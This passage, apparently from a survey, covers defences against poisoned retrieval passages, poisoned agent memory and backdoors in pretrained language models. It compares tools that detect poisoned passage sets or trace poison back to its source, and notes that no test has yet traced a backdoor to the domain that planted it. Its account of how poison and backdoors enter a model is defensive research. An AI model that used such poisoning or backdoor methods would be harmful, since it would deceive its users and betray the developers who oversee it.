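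The second index makes it possible to remove a compromised source completely without deleting other people's text. In a test with 206 documents, each containing three poisoned passages, deleting every affected document removed 1,290 passages, 672 of them clean. Deleting by source removed only the 618 poisoned passages.

The result depends on naming each source correctly, and Kapelinski and Kreutz assigned the names themselves, using labels that already marked which passages were poison. On a real forum, the recorded source might be the forum's domain, so deleting by source would remove every user's posts. The system also can't detect poison, so someone has to find the first suspicious passage.

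Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a tool that flags poisoned sets of retrieved passages before the model answers. It uses gradients to find the words that most influence the model, then checks whether those words recur across the passages. With balanced settings, it caught about 88% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. It also often recovered the attacker's intended false answer. But clean passages can repeat each other too, and false alarms rose to 39% on a small group of clean sets chosen because several passages supported the same correct answer.

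Some AI agents keep notes from earlier tasks in memory, and attackers can poison these notes too. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 poisoned entries, in which a record of where each entry came from helped recovery most. No automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from a legitimate entry without also losing the useful information in it.

Retrieval logs don't help when the behaviour comes from the model's weights. If the user's tax question sets off a backdoor planted during pretraining, every passage in the log may be harmless. Removing a source from the training corpus doesn't change the released model, so the developer would still have to retrain or repair it.

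### Tests from a model to a domain

As of December 2026, no published test appears to have traced a backdoor in a pretrained language model all the way to the scraped domain that planted it. The table shows which part of the tracing each prototype covers.

| Prototype | Starts from | Ends at | What it needs in advance | Tested on planted poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebugLM | A response | A dataset | Tags and a key, added during training | No |
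| UTrace | A misclassified input | A contributor | Known contributors, saved gradients and checkpoints | Yes |
| DataDignity | A question and answer | A document | Answers with known sources | No |
| CodeTracer | A bad code completion | A fine-tuning file | The fine-tuning data | Yes |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Weights before and after a step | A decision on whether the declared data was used | Saved weights, seeds and matching hardware | Yes, with a dishonest trainer |
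| RAGOrigin | A wrong answer | Passages in a database | The database | Yes |
| RAGtrap | A suspect passage | A recorded supplier | A signed record for each passage | Yes |

CodeTracer comes closest to tracing a backdoor to its web sources, since it starts from a backdoored output and finds files in a scraped collection. UTrace identifies a responsible party, but only because the contributors were known from the start.

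Bouaziz and colleagues used secret sequences to connect pretrained models to a known data owner. Their method can confirm that a model used that owner's data, but it can't find an unknown attacker among millions of sites.

This gap exists partly because researchers usually add the poison directly to the training data in their experiments, so there is no domain to find. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced a real poisoned page to its site, but it didn't have a backdoored model to start from. As a result, nobody has measured how errors carry over from one step to the next.
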